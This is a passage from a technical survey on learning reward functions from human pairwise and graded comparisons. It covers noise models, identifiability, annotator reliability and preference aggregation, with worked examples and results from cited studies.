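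Their results involve a change to the reward called *potential shaping*. Let $R$ be the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, and give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, with $\Phi = 0$ at states where a run has ended. The new reward is

$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a complete run, all the added terms cancel except the first, so the return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Without discounting, this is like giving the robot 5 points for reaching the person's hand and taking them back at the end. If $\Phi$ has the same value at every starting state, all returns shift by the same constant, so comparing complete runs cannot reveal the change.

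| What people compare | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Any two clips, with Bradley-Terry errors | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Two complete runs, with Bradley-Terry errors | Potential shaping with equal $\Phi$ at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
| Any two clips, without errors | At least a positive factor and the rewards of impossible steps; at most, also any change to the step rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero |
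| Two complete runs, without errors | At least a positive factor, the same potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable steps |
| Two lotteries over complete runs, without errors | Exactly a positive factor, the same potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable steps |

In the first row, comparisons determine both the zero and the unit, which they otherwise leave open. The known noise scale sets the unit. The zero comes from allowing clips of every length, including an empty clip, whose return is zero. Comparing a single step with an empty clip shows the sign and size of that step's reward. Real annotators don't make such comparisons, and Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when clips have a minimum or maximum length. If all clips are equally long, adding the same constant to every step's reward again leaves the comparisons unchanged, as shown above.

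If the noise scale is unknown, the first two rows also leave a positive factor undetermined, so noisy comparisons of complete runs identify exactly as much as comparisons of lotteries. Knowing the exact return of every complete run would add only the unit and the overall constant. It wouldn't determine how that return is divided among the steps.

The environment determines how much error-free comparisons of clips reveal about a reward's zero and unit. If every run ends after one step, people can only compare single steps with each other and with an empty clip, so their choices reveal only the order of the rewards and where zero falls in that order. In longer runs, people can also compare one very good step with two moderately good ones, which limits how the rewards can be stretched without changing people's choices.

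A *lottery* is a set of runs with a probability for each, and the person is assumed to prefer the lottery with the higher expected return. Suppose the choice is between handover 3 for certain and a gamble that gives handover 5 with probability $p$ and handover 1 otherwise. Their latent rewards were 0.6, 1 and 0, respectively, so the person is indifferent when $p = 0.6$. Ana's and Ben's numbers also give $p = 0.6$, but Cara's give $p = 0.36$, so choices between lotteries can reveal the bend in her scale without anyone reporting a number.

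### Why errors reveal the sizes of gaps

Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons of clips reveal less about the reward than noisy ones. Someone who never errs picks the better clip whether it is better by a little or a lot, so their choices don't show the size of the gap. Noisy comparisons contain more errors when the gap is small, so the error rate can be used to measure it.

Handovers 1, 2 and 3 have latent rewards of 0, 0.2 and 0.6. A person with a Bradley-Terry noise scale of 0.2 prefers handover 2 to handover 1 in 73% of comparisons, and handover 3 to handover 2 in 88%. The log odds are 1 and 2, so the second gap in reward is twice the first. In Cara's ratings, the second gap was eight times the first.

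With only these three handovers, this ratio comes from the logistic formula and not from the person. Skalse and colleagues say that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. The person would also prefer handover 3 to handover 1 in 95% of comparisons. Cara's gaps are 0.6, 4.8 and 5.4, and some increasing function gives probabilities of 73%, 88% and 95% at those gaps. It would be an odd function, but three frequencies aren't enough to rule it out.

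A fourth handover can rule out Cara's rewards. Handover 4 has a latent reward of 0.8, which is 0.2 more than handover 3. Handovers 1 and 2 also differ by 0.2, so the person prefers the better handover 73% of the time in both pairs. Cara's gaps for these two pairs are 4.2 and 0.6, and no strictly increasing function from gap to choice frequency gives 73% at both. If the noise has the same distribution for every pair, equal choice frequencies mean equal gaps, whatever that distribution is.

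The general argument is short. Suppose two reward functions, $r$ and $q$, each with its own noise distribution, predict the same choice probabilities. Then some increasing function $m$ turns the gaps of $q$ into the gaps of $r$. Since the gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C,

$$m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).$$

If the items are varied enough to produce every small gap, the only increasing solutions are $m(u) = a\,u$ with $a > 0$, so $r$ is a positive affine transformation of $q$. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) proves a version of this for language models, where each prompt has its own offset. Learning the relative sizes of gaps therefore doesn't require the logistic formula, although the formula lets a model learn them from fewer items.

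### When the noise differs between pairs

Measuring the sizes of reward gaps from comparisons depends on assuming that the noise is the same for every pair. This assumption could easily fail, because two handovers that differ only in speed may be easier to compare than two that differ in speed, grip and timing, even if the gap in reward is equal. Kallus shows that if the noise may vary from pair to pair, as long as the better option wins more than half the time, the choices identify only which option in each pair is better, not the size of the gap, when the reward model is flexible.

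Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that without any assumption about the noise, choices don't even reveal which option a person values more. Suppose A seems 1 point better than B to a person 70% of the time and 4 points worse the other 30%. The person chooses A 70% of the time, but B seems half a point better on average. Assuming symmetric noise rules this out.

Assumptions about noise can change the conclusions people draw from real data. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite work by Buschena and Zilberman on choices under risk. When Buschena and Zilberman assumed equal noise in every choice, the data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory, but those alternatives no longer did better once the noise was allowed to vary.

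Response times can replace some of these assumptions. If people answer faster when they feel a larger difference, then the rare choices of B in the example above should be quick, because each reflects a 4-point difference. If those choices are slow, the example can't explain them, and the person does prefer A. This method also requires an assumption, but experimenters have tested it extensively.

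### Fitting the wrong noise distribution

Pukdee and colleagues show that when choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting it to unlimited data brings its predictions as close as possible to the true choice probabilities, with more weight on the pairs that people compared more often. Closeness here means Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The learned reward therefore depends on which comparisons the engineer collected.

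For example, suppose a person barely notices small differences but rarely misses large ones. They prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and A to C 95% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model can't match all three rates. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit has a reward gap of 0.86 between A and B, and the same between B and C. If A and C appear together ten times as often as each other pair, both gaps grow by half, to 1.30, even though the person's preferences are the same.

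Kallus used simulated choices of this kind to test the effect on policies. In one version, a gap of 0.5 gave the better option an 88% chance of winning, as in a logistic model. In the most distorted version, the same gap gave it a 51% chance, while a gap of 2.5 still gave it 99%. *Direct preference optimisation*, which trains a policy on the Bradley-Terry formula without a separate reward model, did well with logistic noise and worse as the distortion grew. A method that estimated the noise distribution along with the policy did best throughout. A small experiment with a language model showed a similar pattern, but the methods that estimated the distribution were less stable in that experiment.

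*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) fits the noise as a mixture of three normal distributions, which includes the probit model as a special case and approximates the logistic one.

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating the distribution. Their algorithm changes the policy's settings slightly at random, runs the old and new policies, and has people judge which batch of runs is better on average. After several such comparisons, it moves the settings towards the new policy if that policy won the majority, and away from it otherwise. They prove that this approaches a policy that no small change would noticeably improve, up to an error that shrinks with larger batches. The direction of each preference is enough because a batch of runs is close to a lottery, so people are comparing expected returns. The method's weakness, which they acknowledge, is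 that people may be bad at averaging over large batches.

An error in the noise scale alone is less serious. With comparisons alone and no prior, it only multiplies the learned reward by a constant. With a prior that fixes the size of the rewards, it also changes how much weight the model gives each answer. In the Gaussian process example, assuming a noise scale of 0.1 when the true value is 1 raises the predicted chance of a second win from about two thirds to 96%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that assuming people are more reliable than they are is particularly harmful. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same asymmetry when learning from demonstrations in small grid worlds, where slightly underestimating the expert's reliability was safer than overestimating it.

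### Uses that need a unit

An engineer who only wants the policy with the highest expected return doesn't need the unit. Multiplying all returns by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change how policies rank by expected return. Potential shaping also preserves the best policies, even if the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons are enough for this purpose in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons may not be enough, because a ranking of runs doesn't determine which of two gambles over runs is better. A new environment can also make new steps reachable, and the comparisons contain no information about the rewards for those steps.

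Language-model training usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and the strength of that penalty does depend on the unit. With the standard Kullback-Leibler penalty and a weight of $\lambda$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards differ by 1, and $\lambda = 1$. When the new policy chooses one of these two responses, it chooses the better one 73% of the time. Doubling all rewards raises this to 88%, as would halving $\lambda$. A constant added to the reward of every response to the prompt cancels here too.

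The annotators' reliability affects how far the policy moves. If they become twice as noisy and the loss still uses a noise scale of 1, the learned reward gaps halve and the policy stays closer to the reference model. Kallus points out that fixing how far the policy may drift, and adjusting $\lambda$ to match, makes the result independent of the reward's unit.

Adding several learned rewards together is riskier. Suppose response A is better than B by 1 in helpfulness and worse by 1 in harmlessness, so that with equal weights they tie. If the noise scale is 0.5 for the helpfulness comparisons and 1 for the harmlessness comparisons, the learned gaps are 2 and −1, and A wins. The more consistent set of judgements has received twice the weight, although nobody decided that it should. (Differences in noise between annotators cause a similar problem within a single reward.)

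The unit can also affect which policy a risk-averse engineer prefers. Suppose the engineer scores each policy by its mean return minus half the variance. A safe policy always returns 1, and a risky one has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.8. The risky policy scores higher, 1.1 to 1. If all returns double, the risky policy's mean becomes 3 and its variance 3.2, so the safe policy scores higher, 2 to 1.4. A fixed limit, such as allowing at most 1% of handovers to have a return below −10, depends on the zero as well as the unit. For a language model, a rule that rejects every response scoring below zero could block good answers to one prompt and allow bad answers to another, because each prompt can have its own zero.

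## Combining comparisons from several annotators

Engineers usually collect comparisons from many people and fit one reward model to all of them. These people may differ in how they use the rating scale, how reliably they choose, and what they value. Comparisons remove only the first difference. Ana and Ben make the same choices even though their ratings are far apart. But a hurried annotator still makes more mistakes than a careful one, and someone who likes a brisk handover still disagrees with someone who likes a gentle one.

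### Careful and careless annotators

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, give each annotator $u$ a precision $\gamma_u$ but keep a single latent reward for each item. In their heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model, annotator $u$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

$$P_u(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_u (r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The heterogeneous Thurstone model replaces the right-hand side with $\Phi\big(\gamma_u (r_i - r_j)/\sqrt{2}\big)$. In both models, the precision is the inverse of the annotator's noise scale.

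Suppose handover A is better than B by 1. A careless annotator with a precision of 0.5 picks A 62% of the time, and a careful one with a precision of 3 picks A 95% of the time. If each gives half the answers, A wins 79% of the comparisons, and a pooled model with a noise scale of 1 infers a gap of 1.31. Using the mean precision of 1.75 would give a gap of 1.75. The pooled gap is smaller because the model is fitted to the average of the two choice rates, and the careful annotator's rate is close to 100%.

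This effect grows with the gap. When the true gap is 2, the pooled model infers 1.85, so doubling the true gap from 1 to 2 multiplies the inferred gap by only 1.4. Pooling distorts the reward scale even though no annotator gave a numerical rating and each annotator's comparisons alone would have given gaps in the right proportion.

If the annotators judge different items, the pooled model can also get the order wrong. Suppose handover X is better than a reference handover by 1, and Y is better than the reference by 2. The careful annotator compares X with the reference and prefers X 95% of the time. The careless one compares Y with the reference and prefers Y 73% of the time. The pooled model puts X ahead of the reference by 3 and Y ahead by only 1, so it ranks X above Y.

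Estimating a precision for each annotator fixes this only if their comparisons overlap. From these answers alone, the careful annotator's precision could be 3 and X's lead 1, or the precision could be 0.5 and the lead 6. If the careless annotator also compares X with the reference and prefers X 62% of the time, we can infer that the careful annotator is six times as precise and that Y's lead is twice X's. The absolute precisions still can't be identified, just as a single annotator's noise scale can't, so they are usually scaled to average 1.

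### Learning whom to trust

The loss is convex in either the rewards or the precisions when the other is fixed, but it is not convex in both together. Jin and colleagues therefore alternate between small steps in each, starting with every precision at 1. The fitted model gives careful annotators more weight. When two items have nearly equal rewards, one answer from the careful annotator above carries as much information about the gap as 36 answers from the careless one. When the gap is 1, it carries as much as about seven.

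A precision can also be negative, meaning that the annotator reliably picks the worse item. The model then counts each of that person's choices as evidence for the item they rejected. But reversing the sign of every precision and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the answers can't show whether the majority or the minority has the order backwards. Starting every precision at 1 builds in the assumption that most annotators are honest.

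An earlier model, CrowdBT, describes unreliability differently. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, give each annotator a probability $\eta_u$ of reporting the true preference. If $p$ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that $i$ beats $j$, then

$$P_u(i \succ j) = \eta_u\, p + (1 - \eta_u)(1 - p).$$

A perfect annotator has $\eta_u = 1$, a spammer who clicks at random has $\eta_u = 0.5$, and someone who misread the question and always answers backwards has $\eta_u = 0$. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives the same formula with $\eta_u = 0.95$ for everyone.

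The two models make different predictions for easy comparisons, where the gap between the items is large. If an annotator picks the better item 62% of the time at a gap of 1, either a precision of 0.5 or an $\eta_u$ of 0.77 could describe them. At a gap of 4, the precision model predicts 88% and CrowdBT only 76%. Precision is therefore better suited to annotators who can't see small differences, and $\eta_u$ to those who sometimes answer without looking at the items.

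Jin and colleagues simulated nine annotators comparing 20 items. They scored each model's estimated ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the ranking matches the true one and −1 if it is reversed. With plenty of data, and precisions of 10 for three careful annotators and 0.25 for six less careful ones, the pooled model scored 0.88, and CrowdBT and the precision model both scored 0.96. When all nine annotators were equally precise and the data were sparse, the pooled model did slightly better than the others, presumably because it had fewer quantities to estimate.

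Chen and colleagues simulated less accurate annotators. When annotators reported the true preference half the time on average, the pooled model ordered 54% of pairs correctly and CrowdBT ordered 85% correctly. When the average fell to one third, CrowdBT ordered 11% correctly, because its initial estimates treated every annotator as reliable. Basing those estimates on each annotator's accuracy on five pairs with known answers raised this to 90%.

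The gain was much smaller with real people. In Chen and colleagues' main test, 624 online annotators made 12,728 comparisons of how hard 491 texts were to read. CrowdBT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly at its best setting, compared with 68.6% for a model with a separate noise variance for each annotator and 68.2% for the pooled model. Most of these annotators were fairly reliable, so there was little to correct.

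### When people want different things

Precision models assume that everyone would agree if nobody made mistakes. Suppose instead that 60% of people prefer A to B by 1, and the other 40% prefer B to A by 3. The winner then depends on how one combines their judgements:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Votes without errors | A wins with 60% |
| Mean reward | B is ahead by 0.6 |
| Bradley-Terry choices, noise scale 1 | B wins with 54% |
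| Bradley-Terry choices, noise scale 0.5 | A wins with 53% |

With a noise scale of 1, B wins because the majority, who only slightly prefer A, often choose B by mistake, while the minority, who strongly prefer B, almost never choose A. Halving everyone's noise brings the result closer to a plain vote, and A wins. A reward model trained on these people's choices would therefore switch from ranking B higher to ranking A higher if they chose more carefully, even though their values stayed the same.

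A precision model does not solve the problem. It can fit these answers perfectly by setting A's reward 1 above B's, giving the majority a precision of 1, and giving the minority a precision of −3. On this one pair, the model cannot distinguish people with opposite values from people who judge the items very accurately and deliberately report the opposite. Comparisons of other items would help to tell them apart, unless the minority's values are opposite there too.

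### What pooled comparisons estimate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyze what a pooled model learns when its input omits something that affects the answers, such as the annotator's identity. They assume unlimited data, with every pair equally common, and a model that can give each item any score. They prove that, under these assumptions, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their *Borda count* (named after a voting rule), the average probability that an item beats the others.

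The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three handovers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A, all without errors. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so B's average win rate is 70% and it comes first. If the dataset had contained only A and B, A would have come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by lying. If the majority claims to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

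In other cases, the Borda count gives too little weight to a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The pooled model learns to leave the grant out, although some poorer students can't work out how to afford college without it.

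The learned order matches the order of mean rewards if people's departures from the mean are independent across items and have the same well-behaved distribution for every item, because disagreement then acts like ordinary noise. Advice about the Pell Grant does not meet this condition because people disagree about it far more than about most other advice. In general, no method can recover even the order of the mean rewards from anonymous comparisons. For example, error-free votes split 60 to 40 in favour of A whether the minority prefers B by 3 or by 0.1, but the mean reward can favour B in the first case and A in the second.

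*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for direct preference optimisation, where the policy also follows the Borda count. It treats the average reward across user types as the right goal for a single policy, and says that reaching it requires extra information about the annotators.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden disagreement in a dataset where half the comparisons were about which response was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful answer in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 25% for one trained on both.

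Their alternative predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, much like the earlier model that predicts nine ratings. In one version, the response itself explained at least 77% of the variation in reward after training on one kind of comparison, but only 53% after training on both. This drop is a sign of hidden disagreement. In another version, scoring each response near the bottom of its distribution cut the jailbreak figure to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The method treats the rewards of two responses as independent, so it can show that people disagree about a response but not which groups they belong to.

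### Strength of preference has no common unit

It may be unfair to criticize the Borda count for missing the mean reward, because averaging rewards makes sense only if everyone's rewards use the same unit. From people's choices, we can infer each person's reward gap only relative to the noise in their choices. The 40% who prefer B may care three times as much as the majority, or they may care equally and have a third as much noise in their choices. B wins 54% of the comparisons in both cases, but the mean reward favours B by 0.6 in the first and A by 0.2 in the second.

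Someone therefore has to choose a unit, and using the Borda count makes that choice implicitly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an item's Borda count is the average of its percentiles in people's private rankings, so everyone gets the same range. This prevents anyone from gaining influence through stronger feelings, but it also ignores differences in what people have at stake. Few would deny that losing college aid matters more than reading an irrelevant paragraph, but that judgement depends on knowledge of the students' lives that the comparisons don't contain. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

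### Finding hidden types of annotator

A more modest aim is to identify the types of annotator, so that each type can have its own reward model. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that this is impossible if each annotator compares only one pair of items, even with infinitely many annotators. Asking each annotator to choose a favourite from three items can be enough.

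Suppose half the population likes fast handovers and half likes slow ones. A fast handover has a reward of 2 for the first group and −2 for the second, a slow one has the reverse, and a medium one has a reward of 0 for both. In every two-way comparison, each option wins half the time, just as it would if nobody cared about speed. An unequal split is ambiguous too. If 60% like fast handovers and 40% like slow ones, the win rates are the same as if 20% liked fast ones and 80% didn't care.

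If annotators choose among all three speeds at once, and each option's chance of being the favourite is proportional to $e^r$, each group chooses the medium handover only 12% of the time. People who didn't care would choose it 33% of the time, so the third option makes it possible to distinguish opposite tastes from indifference.

The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, has several conditions:

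- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the multi-option Bradley-Terry model.
- The distribution of weights across people doesn't have very heavy tails. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
- The features of the options vary freely in every direction around zero.
- People's weights are independent of the options they see.

The last condition would fail if annotators wrote their own prompts, since people with different values tend to ask about different things. The theorem also fixes the noise scale at 1 for everyone, so a type still combines annotators' values with their reliability.

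Many varied two-way comparisons from each person would also reveal that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which is very large in a realistic reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, credit the theorem to "Qin et al." and say that identification requires rankings of three or more. This is too strong, because enough varied two-way comparisons from each person would also work.

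Repeating even one question helps distinguish a preference from indifference. In the example, someone with a preference between the fast and medium handovers gives the same answer both times in 79% of cases, compared with 50% for someone who doesn't care. This requires a record of who gave each answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes the related point that anonymous forced choices can't separate lasting differences between people from indifference hidden by the lack of a "neither" option, even with a better estimator.

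Chidambaram and colleagues tested their theory on simulated users who each made one choice and had one of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each user is to belong to each type and training one language model per type on the choices, weighted by those estimates. For the two opposite types, the best model for each predicted 58% of preferences when trained on choices among three options, and 52% and 55% when trained on pairs. For the third type, pairs did slightly better, 65% to 63%. The third option thus made the types easier to find, but accuracy remained well below the 71% to 77% reached by models trained with the true types known.

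### Merging first and fixing the scale afterwards

Combining annotators' answers is easier when they are all estimating the same fact. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) first uses a precision model to merge everyone's comparisons into one ranking. It then discards the fitted rewards and takes the scale from a separate predictive model, such as a program that counts dots in an image. *Isotonic regression* changes the program's scores as little as possible, in squared error, so that they follow the human ranking. If people rank four images from fewest dots to most and the program gives them 2, 5, 3 and 6, the two middle scores are in the wrong order, so both become 4.

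Xie and colleagues tested this on the reading-difficulty comparisons and on 8,700 comparisons of the number of dots in 30 images. The predictive model for the texts had learned from some of the true levels with added noise, and the one for the dots saw only damaged images. The table gives results for one version of the precision model on each task, with the pooled model for contrast:

| Task and ranking method | Tau: people, program, combined | Squared error: program, combined |
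|---|---|---|
| Texts, separate precisions | 0.375, 0.399, 0.410 | 29.0, 8.1 |
| Texts, pooled | 0.340, 0.399, 0.373 | 29.0, 8.1 |
| Dots, separate precisions | 0.922, 0.922, 0.943 | 11.8, 9.6 |

The combined order differs from the people's order only because averaging creates ties. Separate precisions gave a better order for the texts than pooling did, but they did not reduce the squared error. Using CrowdBT for the ranking gave the lowest squared error, 7.6. On the dots, calibrating the program to people's rankings worked better than calibrating it to their numerical estimates at every level of image damage.

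Xie and colleagues also compared their method with Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process. The Gaussian process ranked the dot images almost as well as their method, with a tau of 0.931, but had a squared error of 4,220. The squared error is not a fair measure of the Gaussian process, because its rewards were not meant to be numbers of dots.

The theory gives the method only limited support. Xie and colleagues prove that calibration brings the scores closer to the truth if the human ranking is entirely correct, but a tau of 0.375 is far from that. When they reversed comparisons, accuracy fell gradually up to about 400 reversals and collapsed beyond about 500. They also give a proof that using separate precisions makes rewards less variable than pooling does. The variances are comparable only if both sets of rewards have the same unit, because assuming a higher common precision shrinks both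 the pooled rewards and their variance.

The method also needs a predictive model whose scores already have a meaningful unit. Dot counts and school grades do, but no program measures how pleasant a handover is. If people disagree because they want different things, the first step has no single correct ranking to find.

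## Asking how much better one option is

In a *graded comparison*, the rater also indicates how much better the preferred option is, for example with a slider or with labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". This can reveal a preference between two options that the rater never compared directly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a person finds A much better than C but only slightly better than B, then B must be better than C. Plain comparisons reveal the size of a gap only through how often people choose the worse option, and most large datasets include each pair just once.

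The drawback is that each annotator reports the amount on a personal scale. If annotators subtracted their own ratings, Ana would put handover 5 ahead of handover 3 by 2.8 points and Ben by 6. Subtracting cancels their offsets, so both would answer zero for two equally good handovers, but each difference is still multiplied by the annotator's slope.

### A slider between two videos

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people place a slider anywhere from −1 (strongly prefer B) to 1 (strongly prefer A). Apart from noise, they assume the answer is

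$$d = \frac{r_A - r_B}{\kappa\,\delta}, \quad \text{cut off at } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest reward gap, for that person, between any two trajectories in the set. The person pushes the slider all the way once the gap between two trajectories reaches a fraction $\kappa$ of $\delta$, where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1 and varies from person to person. Handovers 3 and 5 differ in reward by 0.4, and the largest gap among the five handovers is 1. Someone with $\kappa = 1$ moves the slider to 0.4, and someone with $\kappa = 0.5$ moves it to 0.8. Someone with $\kappa = 0.25$ moves it to the end, which shows only that the gap is at least 0.25.

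The response model then adds normal noise with standard deviation $\tau$ and rounds the result to the nearest notch. If the only notches are −1, 0 and 1, the slider becomes a comparison with an "about equal" option. Wilde and colleagues use this three-way choice as their baseline.

The reward is a weighted sum of known features. The computer infers the weights and $\kappa$ together and uses the posterior mean of the weights. Without noise, a plain choice rules out only the weights that predict the opposite order. A slider answer that isn't at either end also rules out all weights that predict a different gap for the given $\kappa$. Wilde and colleagues use this to prove that, without noise, the slider's worst-case error is never larger than a plain choice's.

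Doubling all the weights also doubles $\delta$, so the answers show each gap only as a fraction of the person's own largest gap, with no common unit across people. Because $\kappa$ can't exceed 1, the model also can't represent someone who stops short of the ends of the slider even for the largest gap.

In a driving simulation with ten features, the slider beat the three-way choice whether the robot picked its questions strategically or at random. After 20 questions chosen by information gain, the cosine similarity between learned and true weights was 0.90 with the slider and 0.79 with the three-way choice (0.86 and 0.77 in the paper's running text). The effect on behaviour was much smaller because the best trajectory under the weights learned from three-way choices already earned 98% of the possible reward.

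### What real people did with the slider

Wilde and colleagues then ran two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot served a drink. The trajectories differed in drink, speed, height and route past a pan. Each person answered ten questions per method and rated the resulting best trajectory from 1 to 5. The researchers tested the predictions against ten more slider answers.

| Study | Answer type and questions | Log-likelihood of test answers | Rating of final trajectory |
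|---|---|---|---|
| First | Slider, chosen | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| First | Slider, random | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| First | Three-way, random | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| Second | Slider, chosen | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| Second | Three-way, chosen | −46.0 | 4.2 |

The slider's advantage in prediction is large and statistically significant in both studies, but the ratings of the final trajectories don't differ significantly between the two kinds of answer. Wilde and colleagues suspect that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good trajectory in such a simple task.

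The predictions were not very good. The slider had 21 positions, and guessing evenly among them would score about −30 in natural logarithms. The best models barely beat that, and the three-way models did much worse, giving very low probabilities to the answers people chose. The test also favoured the slider, since all the test answers came from it. When Wilde and colleagues repeated the analysis of the first study with three test answers of each kind, the slider still did better.

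Noise is one reason the predictions are weak. In a pilot with three people, the value of $\tau$ that predicted best was 0.35, or three and a half notches on the slider. A slider with 21 positions could carry up to 4.4 bits per answer, but with that much noise it carries about 0.9, assuming the noiseless answers are spread evenly along it. A plain choice with the same noise carries about 0.55 bits, so the slider is still worth having. Some of the apparent noise may come from a wrong model instead of people answering inconsistently, which is how Wilde and colleagues interpret the high value of $\tau$.

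Participants found the slider harder to use than the three-way choice, rating its ease of use 3.8 and 3.6 out of 5 in the two studies, compared with 4.5 and 4.6. They also didn't find it more expressive, although that was the reason for building it. For expressiveness, the slider scored 3.8 and the three-way choice 4.1 in the first study, and both scored 4.3 in the second.

### A Gaussian process for degrees of preference

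Ten years earlier, Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen (2011), in *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes*, had extended Chu and Ghahramani's model to graded answers. The answer $d$ now lies between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for no preference and values near 1 for a strong preference for A. It follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on that interval:

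$$d \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\nu p,\; \nu(1-p)\big), \qquad p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

The average answer is $p$, the probit model's probability of choosing A, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(\nu+1)}$. With a gap of 1 and $\sigma = 1$, the average answer is 0.76, and the standard deviation is 0.21 if $\nu = 3$ and 0.08 if $\nu = 30$.

With plain comparisons, using a wide scale had exactly the same effect as answering consistently. When people rate how much better one option is, the two have different effects, because $\sigma$ sets how far the answers spread for a given gap in reward and $\nu$ sets how consistently the person uses the scale. The unit of reward is still arbitrary.

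The prior is the usual Gaussian process, and Jensen and colleagues fit the model with the Laplace approximation. Early trials showed that underestimating the noise was more harmful than overestimating it, so they chose a prior for $\nu$ that favours noisy answers. They then simulated comparisons of points on a curve with three peaks. At all three noise levels tested, the graded model needed fewer comparisons than the probit model to predict which of two points was higher. With the correct $\nu$, it learned from noisy graded answers about as fast as the probit model learned from error-free choices. Estimating $\nu$ from the data slowed learning only slightly.

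However, the simulated person graded exactly as the model assumes, with a probit curve and Beta noise. Real people may avoid the ends of a scale or cluster their answers near the middle, and Jensen and colleagues leave these habits to future work.

Nielsen (2015) later used the model in a system for tuning hearing aids, described in *Systems for Personalization of Hearing Instruments*. Each wearer grades pairs of settings, and the system learns a separate reward function for each wearer. It found good settings for up to four parameters within ten to twenty answers, and wearers significantly preferred them to the settings from a standard prescription. A wearer's personal scale does no harm here because each function is learned from only one person's answers, as in robot grasping. Nielsen warns that the learned functions can't be compared across users and suggests comparing predicted answers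 instead. But a predicted answer of 0.8 is also on the user's own scale, so this helps only if users grade alike.

### How differently people use three labels

They don't always grade alike, even with only three labels. Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026), in *WORLDJEN*, had seven annotators compare AI-generated videos and mark the winner as "much", "clearly" or "slightly" better. Three of the annotators judged all 750 pairs, so their use of the labels can't differ because they saw different videos:

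| Annotator | Much better | Clearly better | Slightly better | Average, counting 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 56.5% | 25.9% | 17.6% | 2.39 |
| A5 | 5.2% | 61.2% | 33.6% | 1.72 |
| A6 | 37.5% | 21.6% | 40.9% | 1.97 |

A5 rarely went above "clearly better" and so used almost only two of the scale's three levels. A fourth annotator, A7, chose "much better" 62.6% of the time, but judged only 147 pairs, which may have been easier ones. Inbasekar and colleagues attribute A5's pattern to how A5 used the labels, not to a different view of which videos were better. A5 and the annotator who used the labels most similarly picked the same winner in 76% of their shared pairs, compared with average agreement of 67% in the study.

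These habits don't affect the Bradley-Terry fit, which uses only the winner of each comparison, but they do affect a separate regression that weights each vote by 3, 2 or 1. In that regression, A1's votes count 39% more than A5's on average, though both judged the same videos.

The same thing happens if an engineer turns the labels into *margins*, the amounts by which the winner's reward should exceed the loser's. With margins of 3, 2 and 1, the average margin would be 2.39 for A1 and 1.72 for A5. If A1 judged videos of people and A5 judged landscapes, the reward model would learn that quality varies more among videos of people.

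### Using strength only to rank comparisons

*ResponseRank* sorts comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest instead of using margins. It sorts only within groups where the signs of strength mean roughly the same thing, such as one annotator's answers. It can therefore learn both from an annotator who calls 5% of winners "much better" and from one who calls 60% of them "much better".

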